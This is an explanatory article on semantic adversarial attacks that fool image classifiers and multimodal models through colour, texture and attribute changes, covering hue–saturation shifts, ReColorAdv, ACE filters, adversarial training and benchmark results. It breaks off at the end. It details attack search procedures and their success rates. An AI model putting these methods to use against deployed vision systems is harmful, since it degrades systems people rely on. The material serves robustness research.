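# Colour, texture and attribute changes that fool image classifiers

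## What it means to fool a classifier by changing colour, texture or attributes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "frog", "ship" or "lizard". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong although a person would still label them correctly.

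A semantic attack fools an image classifier by changing a property that people can name, such as the colour of a car, the surface texture of a chair or the hair colour of a face, while leaving the object recognisable. The change can be large, and often anyone can see it. The adversarial examples that started the field, described by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, used pixel changes too faint to notice, and much of the work on attacks and defences since then has kept to small changes of that kind. Semantic attacks also fool classifiers, including some trained specifically to resist small pixel changes.

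### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Write x for an image, F for the classifier and F(x) for the label it returns. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, set out the usual problem and the semantic one side by side. The usual one is:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to F(x + d) ≠ F(x)

Here d is the perturbation, a list of numbers added to the pixel values, and ‖d‖ is its size. A common variant fixes a ceiling ε in advance and accepts any d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε that changes the classifier's label. The formula doesn't require human judgement, because a small enough change cannot turn a frog into a ship, so the altered image can keep the original's correct label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. It lets researchers test a model on new images without asking anyone to label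 them.

The semantic problem drops the size limit and puts a person in its place:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

Ω stands for the human visual system, so the first condition requires that people give x* the same label as x. Because nobody has a formula for Ω, every semantic attack needs a substitute, called a plausibility constraint, which is a rule for keeping the altered image believable. The rule might limit how far a colour may move, or restrict the attack to a library of colours that real objects have. Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of the whole image and left its brightness component unchanged. A plausibility constraint can fail by allowing an image that people would label differently, or one that they would label correctly but find absurd.

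Both formulas also need the assumption that F classifies the original x correctly. They compare the new prediction with the old one rather than with the true label, so if F is wrong about x, an alteration that corrects the mistake satisfies them.

The same issue affects how researchers measure attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model errs, a definition used in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans. By this definition, an attack that alters nothing scores 10 per cent against a classifier that errs on 10 per cent of unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Interpreting a success rate therefore requires knowing which images it counts and how often the model errs without an attack. The same is true of robust accuracy, the share of images that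 a model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Pixel bounds and adversarial training

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. An Lp bound limits the size of the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, and p determines how to measure that size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary Euclidean distance. An L2 bound allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes spread over all of them. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, so a bound of ε lets every number in the image change by up to ε. A common choice is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that most image files use.

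These bounds have to be tight. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) explains that an attacker within an Lp bound can change each pixel independently of its neighbours, and with a large ε could add enough noise to hide the picture. But a tight bound also rules out large changes that don't make the picture harder to recognise. An attacker can darken or lighten a whole photograph quite a lot before anyone notices, because the edges and shading survive, but an L-infinity bound of 8/255 forbids nearly all of that range.

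The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, in their case an L-infinity bound. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each training image. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little damage.

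The inner part used projected gradient descent. This method starts from a random point within the bound and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. The training procedure then updates the model on the resulting images as if they were ordinary ones.

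The result is an Lp-robust model, one trained to keep its prediction under any change within a given Lp bound, though it doesn't always do so. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest attack; on handwritten digits the figure was above 89 per cent. The argument for the training's protection covers only S. A strongly recoloured photograph lies outside S, so the training never produces one. Mądry and colleagues said they chose S to capture perceptual similarity, and named richer notions of similarity as an important direction for research.

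How much damage an attack can do also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute the gradients that projected gradient descent requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output labels, and the number of queries may be capped. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the target, hoping that both make the same mistake. Mądry and colleagues grouped black-box and transfer attacks together and measured 64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against these weaker attacks. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label counts.

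### Describing colour with numbers

Red, green and blue (RGB) values suit cameras and screens, but they are awkward for reasoning about what people see. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that the distance between two RGB values corresponds only weakly to the difference people perceive, and that RGB does not separate brightness from colour.

HSV converts the same three numbers into hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel. It runs from 0 to 1 through red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, then back to red, so 0 and 1 are the same hue. Saturation is colourfulness, with grey at 0. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue components. It serves as a crude measure of brightness, since pure blue and white both have the maximum value of 1 even though white looks brighter.

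Colour scientists have better tools, including the colour spaces CIELAB and CIELUV. According to CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007), a standard from the International Commission on Illumination, the commission recommended these two spaces in 1976 because equal distances in the older coordinate systems did not represent equally perceptible differences. Each has one axis for lightness, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and two axes for colour. The lightness formula is the same in both, but the colour axes differ. In both spaces, the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches the difference people perceive, though CIELAB is known to be uneven among the blues.

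### One pixel, worked through

A pixel of a red car with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) is (0, 0.75, 0.8) in HSV. Its hue is 0, which is red. Its saturation is the gap between its largest and smallest RGB components, 0.6, divided by the largest, 0.8, which gives 0.75. Its value is the largest component, 0.8.

Shifting the hue by one third of the wheel, with saturation and value unchanged, turns the paint green. The pixel becomes (1/3, 0.75, 0.8), or (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) in RGB. Red has fallen by 0.6 and green has risen by 0.6. Each change is about 19 times a bound of 8/255 (about 0.031), yet anyone would still recognise the car.

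The change is also large in the L2 norm. If every pixel in a 32-by-32 image changed this way, the L2 norm of the change would be about 27. The 8/255 bound allows at most about 1.7 for an image of that size.

HSV value has stayed at 0.8 throughout, but perceived lightness is about 46 for the red pixel and 72 for the green one. For comparison, brightening a mid-grey pixel by the full 8/255 raises its lightness by about 3. The calculation starts by undoing the encoding that image files apply to light intensities, which turns 0.8 into about 0.604 and 0.2 into about 0.033. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* then weights red by 0.2126, green by 0.7152 and blue by 0.0722, because the eye responds far more to green light than to blue. This gives a relative luminance of 0.154 for the red pixel and 0.441 for the green one. For all but the darkest colours, CIE (2020) gives lightness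 as L* = 116 × (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16, where Y is the luminance of the colour and Yn that of white.

| Pixel | RGB | HSV | CIELAB lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original red | (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0.75, 0.8) | 46 |
| After a hue shift of 1/3 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) | (1/3, 0.75, 0.8) | 72 |
| After a hue shift of 2/3 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | (2/3, 0.75, 0.8) | 33 |

An attack that holds HSV value fixed can therefore still reverse the pattern of light and dark in a picture. Suppose the red car stands in front of a hedge with the green of the second row. At first the car is darker than the hedge (46 against 72). Shifting every hue by one third turns the car green and the hedge blue, which makes the car much lighter than the hedge (72 against 33). If a classifier fails on the shifted image, the change in hue may not be the only cause.

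### Texture and attributes

Texture is the fine, repeating pattern of a surface, like the weave of a wicker chair. A chair covered in a brick pattern is still a chair. An attribute is a nameable property of the subject of an image that can change without changing the correct label. For example, a person who puts on eyeglasses is still the same person, so a face recognition system should return the same name.

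What counts as an attribute depends on the task. Colour is an attribute of a tomato if the labels are "tomato" and "pepper", but if they are "ripe" and "unripe", colour largely determines the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer when a red tomato turns green has made no mistake.

### Three demands that papers often merge

A claim that an altered image is "still fine" to a human can mean at least three things: people give it the same label, it looks natural, or the change goes unnoticed. People would still call a bright blue banana a banana, but it doesn't look natural. A red car repainted blue in software can keep its label and look natural, yet anyone who sees it next to the original will notice the change. An image can also look natural but no longer belong to its original class, and Hosseini and Poovendran excluded an earlier method from their definition because this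 might happen to its images.

They were less strict about the other boundary. Their formula requires only the same label, but they also wanted the images to look smooth and natural, and at one point they equated looking natural with a perturbation that is "not visible". A hue shift that turns a red car green is visible to anyone who knows the car.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished the demands by asking what a real attacker would need. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past an automatic copyright filter needs only to preserve the content, because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate odd cropping or a filmed television screen. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant inside an advertisement needs a recording that arouses no suspicion, but it doesn't have to resemble a particular original. They found no real-world example of the strictest demand, that nobody can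 tell the altered input from its original. On this view, the faint perturbations that dominated the field were the hardest to justify as a security threat, and visible changes of colour or texture deserved more attention than they had received.

### A definition that human raters can test

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) turns these loose demands into conditions that an experiment can check. It uses the term "unrestricted adversarial example" for an image x′ made from an original x by a transformation that no Lp bound on the pixels describes. The original must have exactly one correct label, and the model f must get it right, which closes the gap in the older formulas. Three conditions follow.

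1. Semantic preservation: the label that human annotators most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. Attack success: f(x′) differs from that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a human rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

In one ratings study, people scored images from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and the tolerance for the difference between altered and real images was 0.2. For the attack to pass, the data must show that the difference is smaller than this tolerance, because a study can fail to find a difference even when one exists.

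The third condition covers naturalness and one sense of going unnoticed. It compares altered images with others from the same source, so a blurry, badly lit picture can pass if the originals are too. It does not require the change to be hard to spot with the original alongside, so a red car repainted a believable blue can satisfy the definition, as it probably should.

Two of the definition's conditions are looser than they first look. Condition 1 concerns only the most common label, so it still holds if agreement among annotators drops from 95 per cent to 50. Condition 3 concerns averages, so an attack can pass it even if some images fail badly. If one altered image in twenty scores three points below the real images and the rest match them, the average falls by only 0.15.

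## Shifting the hue and saturation of a whole image

The simplest colour attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the HSV value channel unchanged. Hosseini and Poovendran introduced this hue–saturation shift in 2018. Some later papers call it SemanticAdv, which is also the name of a different attack from 2020 that edits attributes.

An attacker could also keep value fixed while changing hue and saturation differently at every pixel, but that covers the image with visible noise. Applying the same shift to every pixel keeps the image smooth. A green frog, for example, turns purple but keeps its outline and markings.

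### The search

Write H, S and V for a pixel's hue, saturation and value, and add a star for the altered pixel. The attacker looks for a hue shift δH and a saturation shift δS that solve this problem:

minimise |δS| subject to F(x*) ≠ F(x), where

H* = (H + δH) mod 1

S* = S + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

V* = V

"Mod 1" means that a hue that passes 1 starts again from 0. Saturation has a minimum and a maximum, so the attack clips values that fall outside them. The attack penalises only the saturation shift, because a large one leaves a picture either grey or garish. It doesn't penalise a hue shift of any size, even one halfway round the colour wheel.

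Hosseini and Poovendran approximated the solution with a random search of up to 1,000 trials, numbered from 0. On trial i, the program draws δH from the full hue circle and δS from the range −i/1000 to i/1000. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and the range of saturation shifts widens with each failure. The program applies the shifts to the image, runs the classifier on it and stops as soon as the label changes. The attack is black-box because it needs only the predicted labels.

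The widening range makes small saturation shifts more likely, but the search may not find the smallest one. If the search runs to its end, about a third of its draws change saturation by no more than 0.1, and only about five draws change it by more than 0.9.

*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker with access to the model's internals can replace the random draws with gradient steps on the shifts. This version multiplies saturation instead of adding to it. Greys and whites have a saturation of 0, so multiplication leaves them unchanged, but addition gives them a colour. Software usually assigns them a hue of 0, so with δH = 1/3 and δS = 0.2, a white pixel turns pale green, (0.8, 1, 0.8) in RGB. A positive saturation shift in the original attack can therefore tint a white ship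 and the clouds behind it the same colour.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three networks on CIFAR-10: VGG16, a standard convolutional network; a second VGG16 that they had trained on colour-shifted images as a defence; and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
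| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 8.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. If both columns cover the whole test set, the attack fooled VGG16 on at least 94 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, and the adversarially trained network on at least 90 per cent. The true shares could be a little higher, because the attack may have corrected a few of the networks' mistakes.

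Adversarial training had kept accuracy at 46 per cent under a strong pixel attack, but it made almost no difference against the colour shift. Hosseini and Poovendran included the adversarially trained network partly to check whether their shifts worked by adding something like pixel noise to the image. If they had, a network trained to resist such noise should have been more accurate on the shifted images.

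A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on more than 14 per cent of images. The final figure comes from a worst-case search, in which an attacker keeps trying changes until one works, rather than from the single random change a badly calibrated camera might make.

The attacker can also choose, to some extent, which wrong label the classifier gives. When the search targeted a specific wrong label, it succeeded in 35.4 per cent of attempts on images that VGG16 had classified correctly. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels, so colour changes alone could push an average image into about three of them.

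The defence trained VGG16 on both original images and randomly shifted ones, with hue drawn from the full circle and saturation shifts from −1 to 1. This helped a great deal, but the same kind of shift still fooled the network on at least 23 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Random shifts in training rarely include the worst one for a given image, whereas the attack can try up to 1,000 shifts to find one that works. Adversarial training on hue and saturation instead searches for bad shifts during training. Hosseini and Poovendran expected the network to remain vulnerable to other semantic attacks, since augmentation does not necessarily teach it the features that define an object, such as a frog.

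### What a two-parameter search can prove

A hue–saturation shift is controlled by only two numbers, so it cannot add a hidden pattern to the image. A pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 3,072 numbers independently, so it may find strange images that no ordinary process would produce. Anyone can check a successful hue–saturation shift, and each one is a counterexample to the claim that the classifier ignores overall colour.

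Surviving the search is much weaker evidence, because a thousand random draws do not cover every combination of hue and saturation and include very few large saturation shifts.

A successful attack also does not establish that colour caused the error. Hosseini and Poovendran treated value as the part of the image that holds the object's structure, but lightness can change while value stays fixed, as with the red car. A saturation shift can change lightness even more than a hue shift can. Removing all the colour from the red pixel gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), a light grey, and raises its lightness from 46 to 82. Even a network that used only lightness would therefore receive a different picture after the attack.

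An experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gives some evidence that colour itself matters. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hue of the test images to ten fixed angles, including zero, without searching for the worst. A standard network, ResNet-34, scored 73.9 per cent on the original images and averaged 61.8 per cent across the ten angles, or about 60.5 per cent without the unrotated images. It scored 62.4 per cent on greyscale copies, which remove colour but roughly preserve lightness. Removing the colour lowered accuracy nearly as much as making it wrong, so scrambled lightness is probably not the main reason for the drop under hue rotation.

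An adversarially trained ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 66.0 per cent to an average of 50.6, the largest drop among the nine networks compared. Kihara and colleagues suggest that when adversarial training suppresses fine texture, a network may rely more on colour. That would fit the CIFAR-10 result, but the comparison is confounded because the standard network also trained with RandAugment, a set of random image edits that includes colour changes, and the adversarially trained one did not.

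### When colour is part of the answer

The attack is based on the assumption that people name objects by shape and not by colour. Hosseini and Poovendran support this with a 1988 study of how people extend names to new objects. They cite it in their introduction as evidence that people prefer shape over size or texture, and later as evidence that people prefer shape over colour. They did not ask people to label the shifted images.

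The assumption that a colour shift leaves an image's correct label unchanged is fairly safe for CIFAR-10. Its classes are vehicles and animals, and people don't need colour to tell a truck from a horse. They would still recognise a purple frog as a frog, even though it looks odd.

Fruit is harder. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) contains a test built from 37 kinds of fruit and nine colours.

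The images came from web searches for every combination of colour and fruit, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon", with irrelevant results removed by hand. CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, correctly named 81 per cent of ordinary fruit photographs and 51 per cent of the unusually coloured ones. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* puts the whole drop down to colour, though web pictures of purple lemons probably differ from ordinary fruit photographs in other ways.

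Some of those errors would not count against a classifier. If a hue shift turns a lime yellow and the classifier answers "lemon", a person who sees the image without a caption may well give the same answer, in which case the image is not an adversarial example. The hue–saturation shift accepts any hue and does not include a check of human labels, so its success rate is easier to interpret for trucks and horses than for fruit.

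### Multimodal models

Many newer systems are multimodal models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Most tests of these models on recoloured images use fixed colour changes and report average accuracy, and by that measure the models perform fairly well.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of image change. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the models scored between 85 and 91 per cent with unaltered images. Swapping colour channels and converting the images to greyscale each lowered scores by 3.2 points on average. The channel swap resembles a hue shift, since exchanging red, green and blue values changes hue but leaves HSV saturation and value unchanged. Inverting the colours, which also reverses light and dark, lowered scores by 10.1 points. A separate hue-shift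 test was not among the five most damaging changes for any model.

Even the 3.2 points may overstate the problem. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that MMBench includes some questions about colour, and recolouring an image can change the right answer to such a question.

ColorBench avoids this by using only questions whose answers do not depend on colour. Each of its 493 photographs has nine recoloured versions, which shift the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question is about, or in the largest unrelated region. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions, so the test is a small worst-case search over a fixed grid.

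InternVL2.5-78B, the best of the 32 models, scored 86.2 per cent. Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.7 and GPT-4o 46.2. The test is demanding because it requires ten correct answers in a row. A model that answered each version correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would score only 60. A photograph also counts as a failure if the model was wrong about the original, so the score mixes sensitivity to colour with ordinary error. When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score rose to 69.9, which could reflect steadier answers under recolouring, better answers in general, or both.

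Multimodal models often sample their answers and can give different answers for the same image. Hosseini and Poovendran's search stops at the first changed label, so on such a model it could appear to succeed even if the colour shift had no effect.

Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, controlled for this. They applied colormaps to greyscale medical images. A colormap is a table that assigns a colour to each level of brightness; a hue shift alone would not change a grey image. They used a grey map and five coloured ones, all of which keep brighter areas brighter, and told the models to ignore the colours. For each of 64 chest X-rays, they asked one yes-or-no question and collected three answers per map. They then compared the changes in the answers with those they would expect from repeating the question on the grey image.

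At least one coloured map changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, compared with about 4 expected from resampling alone. GPT-5.4's answer changed on 16, compared with about 5 expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed on 14, which resampling alone could explain. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell from 54 per cent in grey to between 32 and 41 per cent in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often. A more sensitive statistical test found some dependence on the colormap in all four models, including Gemini.

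Much of this effect does not show up in average accuracy. Claude's answers changed on nearly half the X-rays, yet it scored 56 per cent in grey and between 49 and 58 per cent under the coloured maps. But the questions were hard for every model. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and a model that does barely better than that may change its answers easily. The result does not imply that recolouring a photograph of a truck would have a similar effect.

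Optimised attacks can lower multimodal models' scores far more than fixed changes do. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that searches for a damaging pattern of light. It cut the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, from 68 to 24, and that of one version of BLIP-2 from 63 to 6. Light that falls on part of a scene changes its brightness as well as its colour, so these figures don't show how much a worst-case search over hue and saturation alone would lower scores. None of these multimodal tests ran such a search.

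## Remapping all colours with one function

The hue–saturation shift moves every colour in a picture by the same amount, so it cannot warm the reds without also changing the greens. ReColorAdv, an attack that Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in 2019, also applies one rule to the whole image, but its rule can change different colours in different ways. A function f maps each pixel's colour to a new one, and might turn reds slightly orange and greens slightly blue.

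### Equal colours stay equal

Laidlaw and Feizi call this a functional threat model. A threat model is a description of the changes an attacker may make. For an image with pixels x1, …, xn, a pixel attack and a functional attack produce:

pixel attack: (x1 + d1, …, xn + dn)

functional attack: (f(x1), …, f(xn))

The functional attack applies the same function f to every pixel's colour, whereas the pixel attack changes each pixel separately. Two pixels that had the same colour before a functional attack therefore still match afterwards. An evenly painted door stays evenly painted, so a functional attack can make larger changes than a pixel attack without people noticing.

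The hue–saturation shift is a special case of remapping all colours with one function. Laidlaw and Feizi objected that such attacks produce green skies and purple fields. Using one function keeps equal colours equal but doesn't prevent this, so they also limited how far any colour may move and penalised moving similar colours in different ways.

### Building the function

The attack scales each axis of the colour space to run from 0 to 1 and lays a grid of points g1, …, gm across it. For each grid point gj it stores an output colour θj, so that f(gj) = θj. In CIELUV the grid has 16 levels of lightness and 32 levels on each colour axis, which makes 16,384 points.

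Most pixels have colours that fall between grid points. Each of these colours lies in a small box with a grid point at each of its eight corners. Trilinear interpolation sets f at that colour to a weighted average of the eight stored colours, with more weight on nearer corners. For a colour a quarter of the way along the box in all three directions, the nearest corner has weight (3/4)³, or about 0.42, and the farthest has weight (1/4)³, or about 0.02.

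The limit on movement applies to each axis i of the colour space separately:

|θj,i − gj,i| ≤ εi for every grid point j

This also limits the shift of every colour between the grid points, because that shift is a weighted average of the shifts at the eight corners of the surrounding grid cell and cannot exceed the largest of them. In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi set ε to 0.1 on each axis, or about 25/255, which is about three times the common pixel bound of 8/255. In CIELUV they set it to 0.06, which allows lightness to change by 6 units.

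The smoothness penalty compares each grid point with its neighbours N(j):

Lsmooth(f) = sum over j, and over k in N(j), of ‖(θj − gj) − (θk − gk)‖

The penalty is zero if all grid points move by the same amount, and it grows when neighbours move differently. Laidlaw and Feizi considered a simpler rule that would only stop f from sending similar colours far apart. They rejected it because a function that turns the whole picture one colour would satisfy it.

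The limit and the penalty probably restrain the attack more than the rule that pixels of the same colour must change in the same way. Few pixels in a photograph have exactly the same colour, and the CIELUV grid stores 49,152 numbers, sixteen times as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. With more lightness levels in the grid, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so Laidlaw and Feizi kept the number of levels low.

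### The search

ReColorAdv is a white-box attack. It solves this problem by projected gradient descent:

minimise over f: Ladv + λ × Lsmooth(f), within the limits εi

Ladv = max(Zy − max over i ≠ y of Zi, 0)

Zi is the classifier's raw score for label i on the recoloured image, y is the correct label, and λ is 0.05. Ladv measures how far the correct label leads its closest rival, and it reaches zero when the rival catches up. From then on, only the smoothness penalty affects the search. (Laidlaw and Feizi print the two scores in the opposite order, which would suit an attack that aims for label y.)

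The search adjusts the stored colours θj rather than the pixels. It takes 300 steps and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked several versions of ResNet-32, a small convolutional network. They trained one on ReColorAdv images and another on pixel attacks with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. They also tested one trained with TRADES, which uses a pixel bound too but balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable predictions on nearby ones. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

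| Network | Unaltered | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | Pixel attack | ReColorAdv and pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Trained on pixel attacks | 84.8 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 |
| Undefended, greyscale input | 88.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
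| Trained on ReColorAdv, greyscale input | 85.8 | 40.8 | 38.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Training against small pixel changes raised accuracy under the CIELUV attack from 3.0 to 50.6 per cent, slightly more than training on ReColorAdv itself did. But Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept only 8.4 per cent accuracy under the hue–saturation shift.

The size of the change probably explains much of this difference. ReColorAdv's RGB version can alter a pixel value by about three times the bound used in training, whereas turning a red car green altered two of the three values by about 19 times that bound. ReColorAdv can also change similar colours in different ways, so some of its changes may resemble the pixel patterns that a robust network has learned to ignore.

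The accuracies of the robust networks are upper limits, because a longer search might fool them more often. After 100 steps of the attack, the pixel-trained network's accuracy was 55.4 per cent and the TRADES network's was 64.8 per cent. Increasing the search to 300 steps lowered each by about five points.

### Why the colour space matters

Equal steps in RGB can look very different. Adding 0.1 to the green component of a mid-grey pixel raises its CIELAB lightness by about 7, while adding 0.1 to the blue component raises it by less than 1. An RGB limit loose enough to be useful to an attacker in one direction can therefore permit an obvious change in another. In Laidlaw and Feizi's example pictures, the RGB attack left bright green blotches that the CIELUV attack did not.

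The CIELUV attack was also stronger than the RGB version against most of the networks, and the difference was largest for the robust ones. The TRADES network kept 81.3 per cent accuracy under the RGB version and 59.2 per cent under the CIELUV version. Laidlaw and Feizi set limits that they judged to allow similar total change in both versions, and argued that CIELUV lets the attack make more of that change where people are less likely to notice it.

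That argument explains the better appearance more convincingly than the extra strength. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in approximate HSV and in YPbPr, a colour space designed for video signals. Neither matches human perception well, yet both made the attack stronger than CIELUV did. In the same test, an undefended network's accuracy fell to 2.1 per cent with HSV and 2.6 per cent with YPbPr, compared with 4.4 per cent with CIELUV. All three spaces separate brightness from colour, which may be what helps the attacker. The limits in different spaces may also allow different amounts of change, and nobody asked people to rate whether the versions were equally visible.

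### Why greyscale conversion does not help

Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks that convert every image to greyscale before classifying it, but this did little to protect them against the CIELUV attack. Accuracy under the attack rose only from 3.0 to 4.1 per cent for the undefended network, and fell from 45.8 to 38.9 per cent for the one trained on ReColorAdv. Both networks also lost accuracy on unaltered images.

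The greyscale conversion fails because ReColorAdv changes lightness as well as colour. A function that makes reds lighter and greens darker still changes the greyscale picture, even though the conversion removes any shift in hue. The attacker also knows about the conversion and can concentrate on changes that survive it. The conversion also removes information that helped the network recognise the object.

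Greyscale conversion makes more sense as a defence against attacks that leave brightness unchanged. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that shifts an image's colour information by small distances without moving its brightness information. The conversion could block this attack, but it would lower accuracy on unaltered images, and an attacker could respond by adding small brightness changes.

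### Adding small pixel changes

An attacker can combine recolouring with pixel noise. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the combination can produce images that neither change could produce alone.

Their theorem concerns a greyscale image with at least two pixels, each valued from 0 to 1. A pixel attack may change each value by up to ε1. A brightness attack may multiply all the values by a single number c between 1 − ε2 and 1 + ε2, where ε2 is larger than ε1. If at least one pixel is brighter than ε1/ε2, applying the two attacks in sequence can produce every image that either could produce alone, and at least one that neither could.

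An example with two pixels shows why. The image is (0.5, 0.8), with ε1 = 0.03 and ε2 = 0.1. The second pixel is brighter than ε1/ε2 = 0.3, as the theorem requires. Multiplying both values by 0.9 gives (0.45, 0.72), and adding 0.03 to the first then gives (0.48, 0.72).

- The pixel attack cannot produce this image, because the second value has fallen by 0.08 and the limit is 0.03.
- The brightness attack cannot produce it either, because the first value is 0.96 times the original and the second is 0.9 times the original. No single c gives both.

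The same steps prove the general case. Multiplying by 1 − ε2 lowers the second pixel by ε2 × x2, which exceeds ε1 whenever x2 is greater than ε1/ε2. Adding ε1 to the first pixel then means that the two pixels no longer change by the same ratio. The combined attack can also make any change that either attack could make alone, by setting c to 1 or leaving the individual pixels unchanged.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the larger set of images permitted by the combined attack contains more that fool a classifier, which its size alone does not guarantee. The TRADES network scored 59.2 per cent under ReColorAdv and 53.6 under the pixel attack. Even if the two attacks had fooled it on entirely different images, 28.4 per cent of all the images would have resisted both. The combined attack left only 22.0 per cent, so it must have fooled the network on some images that resisted each attack separately.

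Laidlaw and Feizi then added StAdv, an attack that smoothly warps the image by moving pixels short distances. The three attacks together lowered the TRADES network's accuracy to 5.7 per cent. A ResNet-32 trained on this combination scored 3.6 per cent.

Combining ReColorAdv with the pixel attack gives the attacker more freedom, but Laidlaw and Feizi found that it increased the estimated perceptual difference only slightly, and sometimes reduced it. They made this estimate with LPIPS, a measure based on the internal activity of a neural network, rather than with human viewers.

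### Colour filters with fewer parameters

Photo-editing programs let users redraw a curve that maps old brightness values to new ones. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this tool into an attack called ACE. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and gives each piece a parameter θ. For a value x in piece k, the new value is:

F(x) = θ1 + … + θk−1 + (Kx − (k − 1)) × θk

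The parameters cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If they all equal 1/K, the image stays the same. The larger a parameter θ is, the steeper its piece of the curve.

Suppose K is 4 and the parameters are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A value of 0.2 lies in the first piece and becomes 4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32. If we apply this curve to the green channel alone, the red car's pixel changes from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.32, 0.2), a slightly more orange red. The curve also raises 0.5 to 0.7, so a mid-grey road becomes (0.5, 0.7, 0.5), which is visibly green. Black and white never change, because every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

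The road turns green because the filter handles red, green and blue separately. ReColorAdv maps all three components together, so it can change the red of the car without changing the grey of the road. But the filter is much simpler. With one 64-piece curve per channel, it has 192 parameters, compared with the 49,152 numbers in ReColorAdv's CIELUV grid.

An attack may not be much weaker if it remaps each colour channel separately instead of jointly. When Laidlaw and Feizi restricted ReColorAdv to a separate function for each channel, an undefended network's accuracy under attack rose from 4.4 to 8.4 per cent in CIELUV and from 8.2 to 9.3 in RGB.

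ACE's plausibility constraint is a penalty on the distance between each parameter and 1/K:

minimise over θ: loss + λ × sum of (θi − 1/K)²

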